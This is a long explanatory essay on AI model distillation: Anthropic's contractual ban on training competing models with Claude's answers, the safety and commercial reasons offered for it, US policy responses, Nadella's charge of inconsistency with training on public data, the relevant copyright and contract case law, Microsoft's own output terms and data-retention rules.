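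These results justify Anthropic's focus on reasoning, but they also show the limits of hiding it, because a student model that was given only summaries still solved more than 70% of the problems. Without its score before training, it is unclear how much of that it learned from Claude. If it could already solve 70%, it learned almost nothing from the summaries.

Developers that distil their own models report large savings in computing time. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) cites a figure from Alibaba's Qwen team, which trained small Qwen3 models on a larger one with about a tenth of the computing time that reinforcement learning would have needed, and got better results. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and is rewarded if it succeeds. A single reward for a whole attempt gives the model little information about where it went wrong, while a larger model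 acting as a teacher can give feedback on every token.

Alibaba owned both models, so it could use the teacher's scores as well as its text. A company that copies Claude from the outside has less information to use, so it would probably save less. The comparison also leaves out the resources needed to create the teacher and to give the student its basic knowledge before distillation.

### The safety reason

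Anthropic argues that a copied model may have dangerous abilities without the safeguards of Anthropic's own models. When it launched Fable 5, it said that distillation "could indirectly lead to the proliferation of near-frontier AI capabilities". This argument justifies a ban only if distillation copies the dangerous abilities but not the safeguards.

A model trained on Fable 5's answers would lack most of Fable 5's safeguards, because this training doesn't copy the separate classifiers. The new model might learn to refuse some requests if its training examples included refusals, but its developer mainly wants good answers and can discard the refusals. If the developer then publishes the model for anyone to download, users can run it without filters and retrain it to refuse even less.

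Developers who distill a model could add their own safeguards, so Anthropic's argument depends on whether particular developers do. Anthropic says that companies have released distilled models without proportionate safeguards, and cites the Chinese developer Zhipu, which it accuses of distilling the hacking abilities of leading American models.

It is less certain whether the most dangerous abilities survive distillation. Fable's classifiers already block requests for exploits and advanced virology, so a copier can't simply collect those answers. It can still collect general coding and scientific reasoning, which may be enough to reproduce the dangerous abilities. The virus-shell test, in which Mythos 5 did well without special training, suggests that dangerous skills can emerge from general ones, which is presumably why Anthropic wrote "indirectly".

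The only public test of an alleged copy of Fable is mildly reassuring. On July 23, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3. It found that the model was significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). If Moonshot did copy Fable, it failed to copy much of what Anthropic was most worried about. But this is evidence from only one model, and a copier with more time might do better.

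Even if the whole safety argument is right, it supports a different rule from the one in Anthropic's contract. The competition clause forbids Google, which has safeguards for dangerous capabilities, from training a competing model on Claude's answers without permission. It also forbids training a harmless general chatbot much weaker than Claude. But it doesn't stop a customer from training a specialised model with no safeguards, as long as the model doesn't compete (though Anthropic's separate usage policy still applies). If safety were the clause's main purpose, it would probably mention danger or safeguards.

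The clause also does little to restrain the developers that worry Anthropic most, since they are already breaking its rules. It gives Anthropic another ground for suspending accounts, but Anthropic protects its models mainly by using classifiers and tracing coordinated accounts.

### The commercial reason

In the support article, Anthropic also says that customers who train competing models on Claude's answers are using its infrastructure and investment to build direct competitors. This reason fits the wording of the contract much better than the safety reason does, and it explains why the ban applies to careful rivals as well as careless ones.

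Claude's answers are cheap to buy. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges in the Alibaba campaign produced 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, the answers would have cost about $1.4 million at Opus 4.8's price of $25 per million output tokens, plus the cost of the prompts. Answers ten times as long would have cost about $14 million. Both average lengths are made up for illustration, but even the higher figure is tiny compared with the cost of developing a leading model.

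A copier has other expenses, however, because it needs a student model that is already good enough to benefit and the chips to train it. Anthropic itself says, in arguing for export controls, that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips. Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, told Johnson that adversaries could "distill and steal" for 5 to 10 percent of what American companies spend. He may be roughly right, but he offered no calculation, and nobody outside the Chinese labs knows what they spent.

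If rivals could cheaply copy each new model, companies would have less reason to pay for the research behind it. This is a reasonable argument for some protection, and it is the usual justification for patents. Unlike a patent, however, Anthropic's ban has no end date and doesn't require the company to publish its methods.

Anthropic also had a lot of money at stake. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that the company was heading for a stock market listing that might value it at $1 trillion. Jay Ritter, an expert on such listings, thought the Alibaba affair might make Anthropic look strategically important, but he expected investors to worry more about its future profits. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, was less concerned because he thought American companies would still prefer the original to a Chinese copy.

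Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's concern about distillation goes beyond publicity. Copiers are paying customers, and 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of their traffic. Anthropic therefore seems to have been looking past short-term profit. We can't tell from this whether safety or long-term profit mattered more, because either could explain the decision.

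### What Washington has done

American law left a gap for this kind of copying. Export controls can restrict the sale of chips or the transfer of a model, but former Commerce Department official Kevin Wolf told Osmonbekov that "querying it through an API is not exporting the model". The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would close part of this gap, was still in committee in June.

The White House had taken up the issue in April, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, signed a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of exploiting American models. The Next Web reported that the memo told federal departments to share intelligence with AI developers and look for ways to hold the copiers accountable, but announced no sanctions. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43 to 0 for the Deterring American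 AI Model Theft Act in the same week. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would have the government assess these attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them.

The push became much stronger after Kimi K3 came out on July 16, four days after Nadella published his essay. In the following week, several senior officials accused Chinese companies of stealing intellectual property. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". The Entity List is a trade blacklist, and American companies need a licence to supply anyone on it.

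Kratsios was careful not to condemn all distillation. He wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem" and objected to large, covert campaigns to steal American technology. The government's target is therefore narrower than Anthropic's ban, which also covers domestic rivals that pay for access under their real names. But Axios understood the administration to be treating industrial-scale copying as theft if it involved fraudulent accounts, evasion *or* a breach of a company's terms. On that reading, AI companies could partly decide what counts as theft when they write their contracts.

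The threats had led to little formal action by the autumn. In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) said that the government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation and had issued no comprehensive policy on it. Freifeld had reported in June that the Commerce Department was holding off on blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, which may be part of the reason.

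Another proposal in Congress is the AI Cyber Defense Act, which Harrigan and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced in October. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers.

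That definition would be useful, because people who want tougher rules often blur the distinction. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) described distillation as a process that uses false accounts, which would make every instance of it dishonest. The article, published in mid-November, urged the government to pass the Model Theft Act, so the bill had not become law seven months after the committee's unanimous vote.

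On November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report concluding that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on abilities extracted from American models. The report recommended penalizing "illicit extraction". It also found that American firms were helping to supply training data for Chinese models, which a ban on fraudulent accounts would not stop.

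## Whether it is inconsistent to train on public data and forbid distillation

Even if Anthropic has good reasons to forbid distillation, it may be holding its customers to a rule it wouldn't accept for itself. Nadella accused AI companies of roughly this double standard in his July 12 essay.

### The argument

Nadella finds it "ironic" that model providers train on public data and then "turn around and impose restrictive terms on distillation", as PPC Land quotes him. He doesn't spell out the reasoning, but it might run as follows:

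1. AI companies claim a right to learn from other people's work without permission.
2. Distillation is also a way of learning from someone else's work.
3. Like cases deserve like rules.
4. Therefore, AI companies should not forbid distillation.

The conclusion needs one more premise, because a company could also become consistent by asking authors for permission before training on their work. Nadella rules this out because he wants the companies to keep their fair use rights and give their customers more freedom.

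A novelist who thinks AI companies stole her books could accept the charge of inconsistency but reject this remedy. The software developer Manton Reece (2026) quoted the passage on his blog and thought both fans and sceptics of AI could agree with it. They can probably agree that something is unfair, but they would fix it in opposite ways.

Nadella's next sentence lends the novelist some support. He warns that "if learning flows in only one direction", the economic value will go to the owners of the learning infrastructure instead of the people who created the knowledge. He is worried about businesses that use AI, but his warning applies at least as well to authors.

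The argument depends mostly on whether training on public data and distillation are comparable. Defenders of the ban can point to differences in what people have agreed to, what they have paid for and whom they are copying.

### What the customer agreed to

Copyright binds everyone, which is one reason the law limits it. It expires, doesn't cover facts or ideas, and has exceptions such as fair use. But a contract binds only the people who accept it. A company that signs up for Claude has agreed not to train a competing model on its answers, while a developer that reads a public web page has often not agreed to any terms.

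An AI company can therefore train on public data and forbid distillation without contradicting itself. It can apply to everybody the rule that you may learn from anything you obtain lawfully, unless you have promised not to. This rule allows training on a published article but not distilling Claude, because the distiller has promised not to do that.

Authors can reply that they never had a realistic chance to ask for such a promise. Since October 2024, Penguin Random House has printed a notice in its books that refuses permission to use them for training AI, but someone who buys a paperback doesn't sign anything. Anthropic bought millions of printed books, had them cut apart and scanned, and trained on the text. The difference between copyright and contract is real, but it favours those who can make people accept terms before using a product, as a software company can with an "I agree" button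 and a novelist can't.

This reply shows that the rule may be unfair, but not that AI companies apply it inconsistently. Their conduct is better evidence of that. Some websites' terms of service forbid scraping, which means collecting pages automatically. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic had scraped the site to train Claude in breach of Reddit's user agreement. Anthropic disputed the claims. If Reddit is right, Anthropic disregarded the same kind of term that it expects its own customers to obey.

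The rule is coherent, but Anthropic hasn't always followed it. It downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries, so it can't say it obtained all its training data lawfully.

### What the customer paid for

Another possible difference is that people put text on the web for anyone to read, whereas Anthropic sells Claude's answers. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, made a similar distinction in June 2024. He called open-web content "freeware" and said that the understanding since the 1990s had been that it was fair use: "Anyone can copy it, recreate with it, reproduce with it."

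The literary scholar Martin Paul Eve (2024) replied that this showed "a deeply problematic understanding of copyright". Eve has the stronger legal argument. Authors have copyright in a blog post as soon as they write it, and they don't give it up by letting people read the post for free. Fair use is a defence that depends on what the copier does with the work, so material can't be fair use simply because of where it appeared.

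Suleyman's principle would also weaken the ban on distillation. People post Claude's answers on forums and put code it wrote in public repositories. If anyone may copy whatever is on the open web, a rival may collect those answers and train on them. Anthropic's contract wouldn't bind a rival that had never been a customer.

Many of the disputed works were never free, since publishers sell books and many newspapers charge for their articles. If payment matters, a distiller who pays Anthropic for each answer seems to have a stronger case than a developer who trains on a pirated novel.

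Anthropic could reasonably argue that the price of an answer covers ordinary use but not the right to build a competitor, much as a cinema ticket doesn't include the right to film the screen. But an author can say the same about the price of a paperback, so the argument doesn't distinguish distillation from training on public data.

### One source or millions

The most promising difference is the number of sources. A language model learns from millions of works, and no single book contributes much to it. A model trained on a particular biography usually doesn't replace that biography. A company that distils Claude takes what it needs from one firm, often to make a substitute for that firm's product. The harm falls on that firm alone, and it can point to the sales it lost.

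People who object to training have a good answer to part of this. Spreading a loss across millions of people doesn't reduce the total, and it leaves each of them with little reason to sue. Some people inside Microsoft apparently had similar views. *AI Copyright Defense Hurt by Microsoft's Own Theft Quote* (Mills, 2026) reports that Brent Hecht, a director of applied science at Microsoft, described AI data scraping as "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions" in messages that became public in September 2026 through The New York Times' lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI.

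Harper (2026), in *Microsoft Exec Warned AI Web Scraping Makes A Mockery Of Fair Use*, reported that executives at the two companies had debated whether AI training was "the largest theft of labor in human history". The headline of Hale (2026), *Microsoft exec said AI scraping was ‘the largest theft of labor’*, attributes the phrase to a Microsoft executive. These remarks show that some people at Microsoft, whose chief executive calls fair use for training necessary, sympathised with the authors' complaint, but they are employees' opinions and don't settle the law or the ethics.

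Authors also say that models do replace their work, even if they don't always replace a particular book, because a model trained on many sources can substitute for them as a group. A model trained on thousands of romance novels can write new ones very cheaply, and a person who asks a chatbot about the news may not visit the newspaper that reported it.

When AI companies argue that distillation is wrong because it produces a cheap substitute, they strengthen the case of authors who say the same about AI models. A company could reply that a copy of Claude competes with Claude much more directly than Claude competes with a novel. That is plausible, but the reply is less convincing for a news site or a programming forum whose visitors now ask Claude instead.

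Tarry Singh, who runs an AI advisory firm, concluded that each of the AI companies' positions is defensible on its own but that together they form "a business posture rather than a principle" (Singh, 2026, *Nadella's Half-Drawn Ledger*). This is slightly too harsh, because a company could permit training and forbid distillation on the principle that people should keep their promises, or that nobody should copy a single rival in order to replace it. But both principles create difficulties for AI companies. The first would oblige them to respect websites' terms, and the second raises the question of whom their own models replace.

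### What the courts have said about training

The "fair use rights" in Nadella's essay are less secure than his wording suggests. American courts decide fair use case by case, weighing four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on its market. The US Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that training on copyrighted works is not "categorically fair use", as Mills notes. It also concluded that such training may be "prima facie infringement", meaning it infringes unless the developer has a defence.

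Two federal judges in California ruled for AI developers in June 2025, but for different reasons. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic for using their books to train Claude. Judge William Alsup found the training highly transformative and therefore fair use, and compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. He also ruled that Anthropic could scan books it had bought, but he did not excuse the pirated copies it had kept in a permanent library.

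Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had presented too little evidence of market harm. He thought that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases, since a model can flood the market with competing works. He also rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren, because no child can produce competing books nearly as fast.

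Anthropic then settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. The court gave final approval in July 2026, the same month as Nadella's essay. Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use, so the settlement doesn't prove that Anthropic had to pay for training, although people sometimes read it that way. It compensates authors for past piracy and doesn't include a licence for future training.

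The ruling that bears most directly on distillation came from a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, on September 29, 2026. The case concerned a legal search tool that ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. ROSS asked to license Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused because ROSS was a competitor. ROSS then bought about 25,000 sets of legal questions and answers from a contractor, whose lawyers had written many of them from Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries its editors attach to court decisions. The Third Circuit held that this was not fair use. According to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), the court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, so it left open whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use.

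ROSS did something close to distillation when it used one established company's answers to train a cheaper rival, after the company had refused to cooperate. The decision gives some support to the idea that copying one competitor is worse than learning from millions of sources. If Nadella's argument is that the law already treats all learning alike, the decision counts against it. However, ROSS lost because people had written the headnotes and Thomson Reuters held the copyright in them. Anthropic has a weaker copyright claim to Claude's answers.

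On September 4, 2026, Microsoft asked a court in New York to rule that training language models on books is fair use, according to *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books* (Constantin, 2026). Microsoft said that an expert had found only 24 responses that matched book passages in 8.2 million Copilot conversations, and none for 202 of the 212 books in dispute. This is good evidence that Copilot seldom recites books to its users, but it does little to answer the authors' other complaint, that their books were copied to train the model.

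Microsoft was therefore defending in court the same right that Nadella had called necessary in his essay two months earlier.

### Whether anyone owns a model's answers

American copyright protects only works with a human author. A federal appeals court in Washington confirmed this in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, after a computer scientist tried to register a picture with his AI system named as its author. The Copyright Office had concluded two months earlier that writing a prompt generally doesn't make someone the author of the output, because the prompt gives too little control over it. A person who substantially edits or arranges the output can own the copyright in that contribution.

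When Claude answers an ordinary question, copyright probably doesn't protect the answer. Even if it did, that wouldn't help Anthropic much, because its terms give the customer any rights Anthropic has in the output.

AI companies claim more control over their models' output, which has little or no copyright protection, than they are willing to grant authors over novels, which have full protection. Two judges have let AI companies train on novels without permission, yet Anthropic forbids its customers to train a rival model on Claude's answers. This is probably the best version of Nadella's charge, because it doesn't depend on a loose comparison between two kinds of "learning".

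This still isn't a contradiction, since people often make binding promises about things nobody owns. An employee can promise to keep a fact secret even though nobody can copyright it. But the lack of ownership means that the ban depends almost entirely on contract law.

### Whether the ban would hold up in court

Courts usually enforce online terms that a customer clicked to accept, as a business does when it opens a Claude account. So a court might award damages against a customer who trained a competing model. That outcome is uncertain, though, because federal copyright law overrides some contracts that duplicate copyright protections.

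*ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) helps Anthropic's case. A man bought a CD-ROM of phone listings under a licence for personal use only, then sold access to the listings online. Phone numbers can't be copyrighted, but the court enforced the licence because it bound only the buyer. Similarly, Claude's answers may not be protected by copyright, but users may still be bound by the terms they agreed to.

More recent rulings have gone the other way. In 2022 an appeals court in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a song lyrics site, that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms. The court thought this was really a copyright claim. In 2024 Judge Alsup dismissed X's original claims against Bright Data, a company that scrapes websites, partly because X was trying to create its own private version of copyright over posts that belonged to its users. Anthropic would have to explain why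 a ban on training with answers that belong to its customers is any different. It could reasonably say that its customers have signed up and paid for a service, while a scraper reads public pages.

Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley questioned such terms in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). They argued that model outputs mostly fall outside copyright, which leaves unclear what the companies are licensing, and that courts would probably be less likely to enforce clauses against competitors than clauses against harmful uses. They also noted that no developer had yet sued for damages or an injunction over such terms, although people routinely broke them.

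The clause also raises competition questions. California, where Anthropic is based, has an unusually strong rule against contracts that stop people from doing business. Its supreme court held in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) that judges should assess such restraints between companies by whether they harm competition more than they promote it. Anthropic could argue that the ban promotes competition because it protects the investment that produces new models. A customer could argue that the ban protects Anthropic from competition by the firms that know its product best.

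Under federal antitrust law, a challenger would normally have to show that Anthropic has a great deal of market power or that it agreed with its rivals to impose the ban. Market power would be hard to show while OpenAI and Google sell comparable models. Several companies use similar clauses, which doesn't prove an agreement but does mean that customers can't escape the restriction by switching from one leading provider to another.

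Even if courts would not enforce the clause, it could still be useful to Anthropic, because a company can generally close a customer's account without first winning a lawsuit. A lab that opens thousands of accounts under false names has probably committed fraud, whether or not the ban on competing models is valid.

### Training your own model or copying someone else's

Readers could take Nadella to be making either of two demands. The weaker is that companies should be free to tune their own models on the answers they get in the course of their work. The stronger is that anyone should be free to copy a model's general abilities.

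In the essay, Nadella makes the weaker demand. His prediction is about businesses training "their own models", and PPC Land also quotes his advice that they keep the ability to use outputs "from your own tasks and queries". Under that demand, an insurer that has used Claude to assess 40,000 claims could train a small model on those assessments. In the passage, he does not defend a lab that sends Claude millions of artificial questions to collect its answers.

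The argument from consistency, if it works, supports more than Nadella demands. AI companies didn't limit themselves to text from their own tasks. They copied as much of the web as they could and built general-purpose products with it. If similar cases should follow the same rules, a rival should be able to do the same with Claude's output. Nadella would therefore need either to justify his modest demand differently or to demand more.

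A better justification for the modest demand is that the insurer's staff chose the questions, supplied the documents and corrected the mistakes, so the results are partly their work. This would also explain why the insurer deserves more freedom than a stranger who wants to copy Claude, and it is closer to the essay's main theme, companies' control of their own knowledge.

Anthropic's terms already let the insurer train a model to sort or summarise claims. They are stricter about models that write open-ended text, so a hospital that wanted its own model to draft letters to patients might need Anthropic's approval even if it never sold the model. Relaxing this restriction would give Nadella much of what he asks for, and Anthropic would give up little.

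The two demands are harder to separate for very large customers. The insurer's tasks are all about insurance, but a company that runs a general assistant for 100 million people has "its own tasks and queries" on almost every subject. If it could train on Claude's answers to all of them, it could build a fairly complete rival without sending any artificial questions. Microsoft, which uses Anthropic's models in Copilot, is one of the few companies for which the weaker demand might amount to the stronger one.

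### Microsoft's own terms

Microsoft also forbids some training on the outputs of its AI services. Under the August 2026 version of its Product Terms, customers own their outputs but may not generate them for the "express purpose" of creating data to train models with "substantially similar functionality to a Microsoft AI service". Several other services have stricter rules.

| Microsoft service | Training that the terms forbid | Room for a customer's own model |
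|---|---|---|
| Generative AI services in general | Generating outputs expressly to train a model similar to a Microsoft AI service | Considerable |
| Foundry Tools, such as speech and translation | Any use of their data to build "a similar or competing product or service" | Some, if the product is different |
| Bing search results supplied to AI applications | All training | None |
| Office applications that bots operate | All training on the resulting outputs | None |
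| Consumer AI services, under terms announced in 2023 | Training "any other AI service" | Little or none |

The general rule clearly conflicts with the stronger demand, since a company that used Copilot to produce training data for a rival assistant would be breaking the rule. Like Anthropic, Microsoft trains on public data, defends this as fair use and restricts what customers may train on its models' outputs.

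The rule restricts the weaker demand less because, read literally, it covers only outputs that a customer generates *in order to* train a similar model. A bank that uses Copilot for its ordinary work and later trains on the saved answers seems to fall outside the rule, because it generated the answers for another purpose. Nadella recommends something close to this. A bank that sets out to build its own writing assistant from Copilot's answers is more likely to break the rule, even if it never competes with Microsoft for customers, because the rule depends on whether the two products do similar things.

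The rules for some other services also conflict with the weaker demand. Microsoft's *Terms of Use for Grounding with Bing Search* forbid customers to train any model on the output, "including without limitation your proprietary AI Model". Microsoft may have a special reason for this, since search results contain other people's content. That reason is less convincing for the Office rule. According to Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026), the company added that rule to the terms on May 1, ten weeks before the essay, and described it as a clarification. The consumer rule, as reported in MSPoweruser's *Microsoft updates Services Agreement to prevent reverse engineering and data scraping*, is broader than Anthropic's ban because it applies whether or not the new service competes.

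The Product Terms make an exception for models that Microsoft itself sells through Foundry, including OpenAI's, but only where the Foundry terms expressly permit the training. Microsoft's list of extra conditions for particular models has no entry for OpenAI. Microsoft has also offered an Azure feature that saves a large OpenAI model's answers and uses them to fine-tune a smaller OpenAI model. A customer who uses it is distilling with permission, and both models stay on Microsoft's cloud.

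Developers' rules on distillation vary. Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, forbids Foundry customers to use its outputs to "train, distill or fine tune any other AI models". Meta tolerates distillation of Llama, under conditions that explicitly mention distilled models and mainly ask the customer to display the words "Built with Llama".

None of this makes Nadella's criticism of the industry wrong. But he called the "status quo" ironic without mentioning that Microsoft is part of it, and PPC Land points out that he announced no change to Microsoft's contracts in the essay. Microsoft's log of changes up to November 15 lists a clarification of its terms on outputs that month, but it doesn't show that Microsoft lifted the restrictions on training. Nadella could have applied his principle to Bing or Office without waiting for Anthropic.

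Microsoft also uses distillation for its own models. Nadella described this in June, a month before the essay, in the technology newsletter Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*. He said Microsoft had wanted models with "clean lineage" that it could license to businesses to improve further, so it avoided distillation during most of their development. But at the very end, he said, some of the performance gains came from a form of distillation, because "we have all the OpenAI IP".

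Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's technology, so it broke no promise by doing this. It got the licence through a partnership in which it invested billions of dollars. A smaller company that wanted the same gains from OpenAI's best model would need OpenAI's permission. The right Nadella asks for in his essay would cover only the answers to that company's own questions.

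## Nadella's alternative and Microsoft's interest in it

Nadella's essay is mainly about his worry that companies give away valuable knowledge whenever they use someone else's AI model, and only one sentence concerns distillation. He proposes that companies build their own AI systems around the models they rent, and Microsoft sells much of what they would need to do that.

### Arrow's paradox, reversed

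The essay's title refers to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who asked in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) whether a free market would produce enough research. One obstacle he found is that information is hard to sell. If an inventor offers a steelmaker a better way to harden steel, the steelmaker can't tell what the method is worth until he has heard it, and by then he has no need to pay for it.

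Arrow noted that the problem would go away if the seller could keep property rights in the use of the information. He doubted that any law could fully achieve this, because using information productively reveals some of it and employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs.

Nadella thinks AI puts the buyer at risk instead. A company that wants useful answers has to tell the model about its customers, prices and methods, so it pays "twice", with money and with knowledge. He calls the information it reveals "exhaust". According to PPC Land, this includes prompts, the tools the company's AI agents use and "especially the corrections people make when the model is wrong".

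A freight company might use a model to plan deliveries. Its dispatcher would keep correcting the plans because, for example, one port closes early on Fridays and one customer accepts late deliveries but never partial ones. No single correction is much of a secret, but a few thousand would contain much of what an experienced dispatcher knows. Nadella borrows a phrase from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote about the "knowledge of time, place, and circumstance" that only people on the spot have.

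The freight company's problem is confidentiality, which isn't quite Arrow's paradox in reverse. Arrow's steelmaker can't judge what he is buying, whereas the freight company can try a model for a few dollars and see whether the plans are any good. Confidentiality is also a much older problem than AI. Companies reveal their secrets to lawyers and consultants, who may work for a competitor next year, and they deal with this mainly through contracts.

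Nadella writes that his paradox "needs its own equivalent" of the patent. A binding promise not to train on a customer's data is an obvious candidate, and Arrow's remark about property rights suggests it could solve much of the problem. It would be imperfect because a customer can't easily check whether the seller keeps the promise.

Arrow's paper also raises a difficulty that Nadella doesn't discuss. Passing on existing information costs very little, so society benefits most when everyone can use it freely. If every freight company's model knew about the port's Friday hours, deliveries would improve everywhere. Arrow also saw that people have little reason to produce information they can't profit from, so this doesn't show that AI companies should take it without permission. But the loss Nadella describes falls on the firm, and may be smaller for the economy as a whole.

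### Token capital and the five priorities

Nadella had introduced the ideas behind his alternative in an earlier essay on June 14, which climateerinvest's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* (2026) reproduces. He wrote about the future of the firm and described "a real cognitive loop between people and digital systems". According to Free Press Journal's *You Can Never Offload Human Learning*, he thinks every company must build two kinds of capital. Human capital is the knowledge, judgement and relationships of its people, and token capital is its own AI capability.

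In the freight company's loop, the model might propose a plan, which the dispatcher corrects. The company saves the correction and uses it to improve the model's instructions or train its own model. The next plan is better, so the dispatcher can spend her time on harder cases. The improvement carries over to another model if the company keeps the corrections.

The loop helps explain his July 15 remark that two companies shouldn't own all the world's token capital. The remark could be a complaint about market share, but in the context of the essays it also reflects a fear that companies selling models will end up with what their customers' employees have taught those models. He must have been describing a possible future, since any company with its own tuned model already owns some token capital.

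The July essay turns this into five priorities: control, capability, choice, cost and compound. For control, a company should write its own evals (tests of how well a model does that company's work) and keep its records, its feedback and the ability to use the outputs from its own tasks. For capability, it should train or tune models on its real workflows inside its "tenant boundary", its own closed-off part of a shared cloud.

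Choice is about whether the company could carry on if it lost a particular model. To keep costs down, Nadella recommends separating the software that assigns tasks to models (the orchestration layer) from any one model, so the company can use the cheapest model for each task. He expects the first four priorities to produce the fifth, a learning loop whose gains compound.

The June suspension most strongly supported the advice about choice, because customers who depended on Fable 5 lost it through no fault of their own. Nolan reported that the episode made companies think about using more than one AI supplier. A company with its own tests and a replaceable model could have found a substitute within days.

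The advice about capability is much harder to follow. PPC Land notes that Nadella doesn't say how a smaller company without engineers would build its own training environment. A freight company with 40 employees could write a few dozen test cases and keep a copy of its corrections, but it probably couldn't train a model on them, and might gain little if it did. Nadella also doesn't estimate how much value companies lose through exhaust or cite research that measures it.

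### Whether AI companies learn from their customers

Nadella's statement that models learn from exhaust is misleading if read literally. The parameters of a model like Claude don't change while people use it. If a dispatcher tells Claude that a port closes early, the correction affects the rest of that conversation, and perhaps later ones if the product saves notes for her account. A dispatcher at a rival company would benefit only if the provider kept the conversation, selected it as training data and used it to train a later model.

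Keeping data, checking it for misuse and training on it carry different risks, and Anthropic has different rules for each.

| What the provider does | Main risk to the customer | Business use of Fable 5 at launch | Consumer use of Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores prompts and answers | A breach, a court order or a broken duty of confidentiality | 30 days, or up to two years for flagged content | Usually 30 days, but up to five years if the user allows training |
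| Reviews them for safety | A reviewer sees confidential material | Automated checks by default; approved staff may read some content, and Anthropic logs their access | Automated checks, with human review of some content |
| Trains new models on them | The customer's knowledge may reach competitors | No, unless the customer agrees | Yes, if the user's settings allow it |

Nadella's complaint is mostly about training on customer data, which Anthropic's business contract rules out by default. PPC Land describes two exceptions in the documentation for connecting Claude to HubSpot, a maker of marketing software. Anthropic may train on data when customers choose to send feedback or join a training programme. The feedback exception comes close to what Nadella fears, because an employee who marks an answer as bad and explains why may give Anthropic the sort of correction he describes without a manager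 deciding to share it.

His claim fits consumer accounts better. In 2025 Anthropic began asking people on its free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their chats. If a dispatcher works from a personal account with that setting on, a future Claude could learn her employer's methods from her chats. Microsoft also treats consumer and business data differently. It promises business customers that it won't train its foundation models on their Copilot data, but in 2024 it announced that it would train on consumers' Copilot conversations unless they opted out.

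Nadella goes too far when he writes that "the current regime does precisely the transfer" companies fear. Some sellers already promise not to make that transfer. Reddit, for example, promises in its advertising terms that its AI suppliers won't train on advertisers' material. Customers can also push other sellers to do the same. In July 2026 HubSpot published new terms for a data service, and customers asked how the service interacted with a setting that lets HubSpot train AI models on their data. The company withdrew the terms four days later.

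A seller can also learn from its customers without training on anything they write. If thousands of freight companies buy Claude, Anthropic can see from its sales alone that a product for freight companies might do well. Arrow observed that a business learns about demand in its field simply by operating, and supermarkets have long used such knowledge to launch their own brands. A confidentiality clause is unlikely to stop this. This is a more plausible way for AI companies to end up competing with their customers, but it involves much less of the know-how that Nadella says is leaking.

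Nadella's argument is stronger when he says that buyers learn very little about what the seller is learning. A customer can't inspect Anthropic's training data, so it has to rely on the contract and on Anthropic's fear of lawsuits and lost business. That may be enough for a company planning deliveries, but not for one designing a new drug.

### The 30-day rule and Microsoft's own employees

Before Fable 5, some businesses had zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic didn't keep their prompts and answers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* explains that the new 30-day retention requirement overrode those agreements and that customers could not opt out. Little changed for people on Pro and Max plans, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

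The rule also applied to customers who used the model through another company's cloud. According to Anthropic, zero retention was unavailable in any workspace or Azure subscription with access to the models the rule covered. A company could keep zero retention for older Claude models, but apparently only in workspaces or subscriptions without access to Fable 5.

lebovic's *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a discussion thread among programmers, quotes Anthropic's promise not to train new Claude models on the retained data or use it for "any non-safety-related purpose". The promise still allows safety uses, which could include improving the classifiers. Anthropic also said it would delete the data after 30 days "in almost all cases". One commenter objected that this wording lets the company keep the data for as long as it likes. That overstates the problem, because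 Anthropic's general policy sets a two-year limit for flagged content. But Anthropic decides what to flag, so a customer can't be sure that its data will be gone after 30 days.

The same commenter said programmers were especially uneasy because a coding agent reads the files it works on, so "all traffic" can amount to a company's entire codebase.

The promise not to train on customer data addresses the concern that a rival's model will learn a company's methods, but it doesn't help a hospital or law firm whose duty of confidentiality restricts where it may store records. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models for similar reasons.

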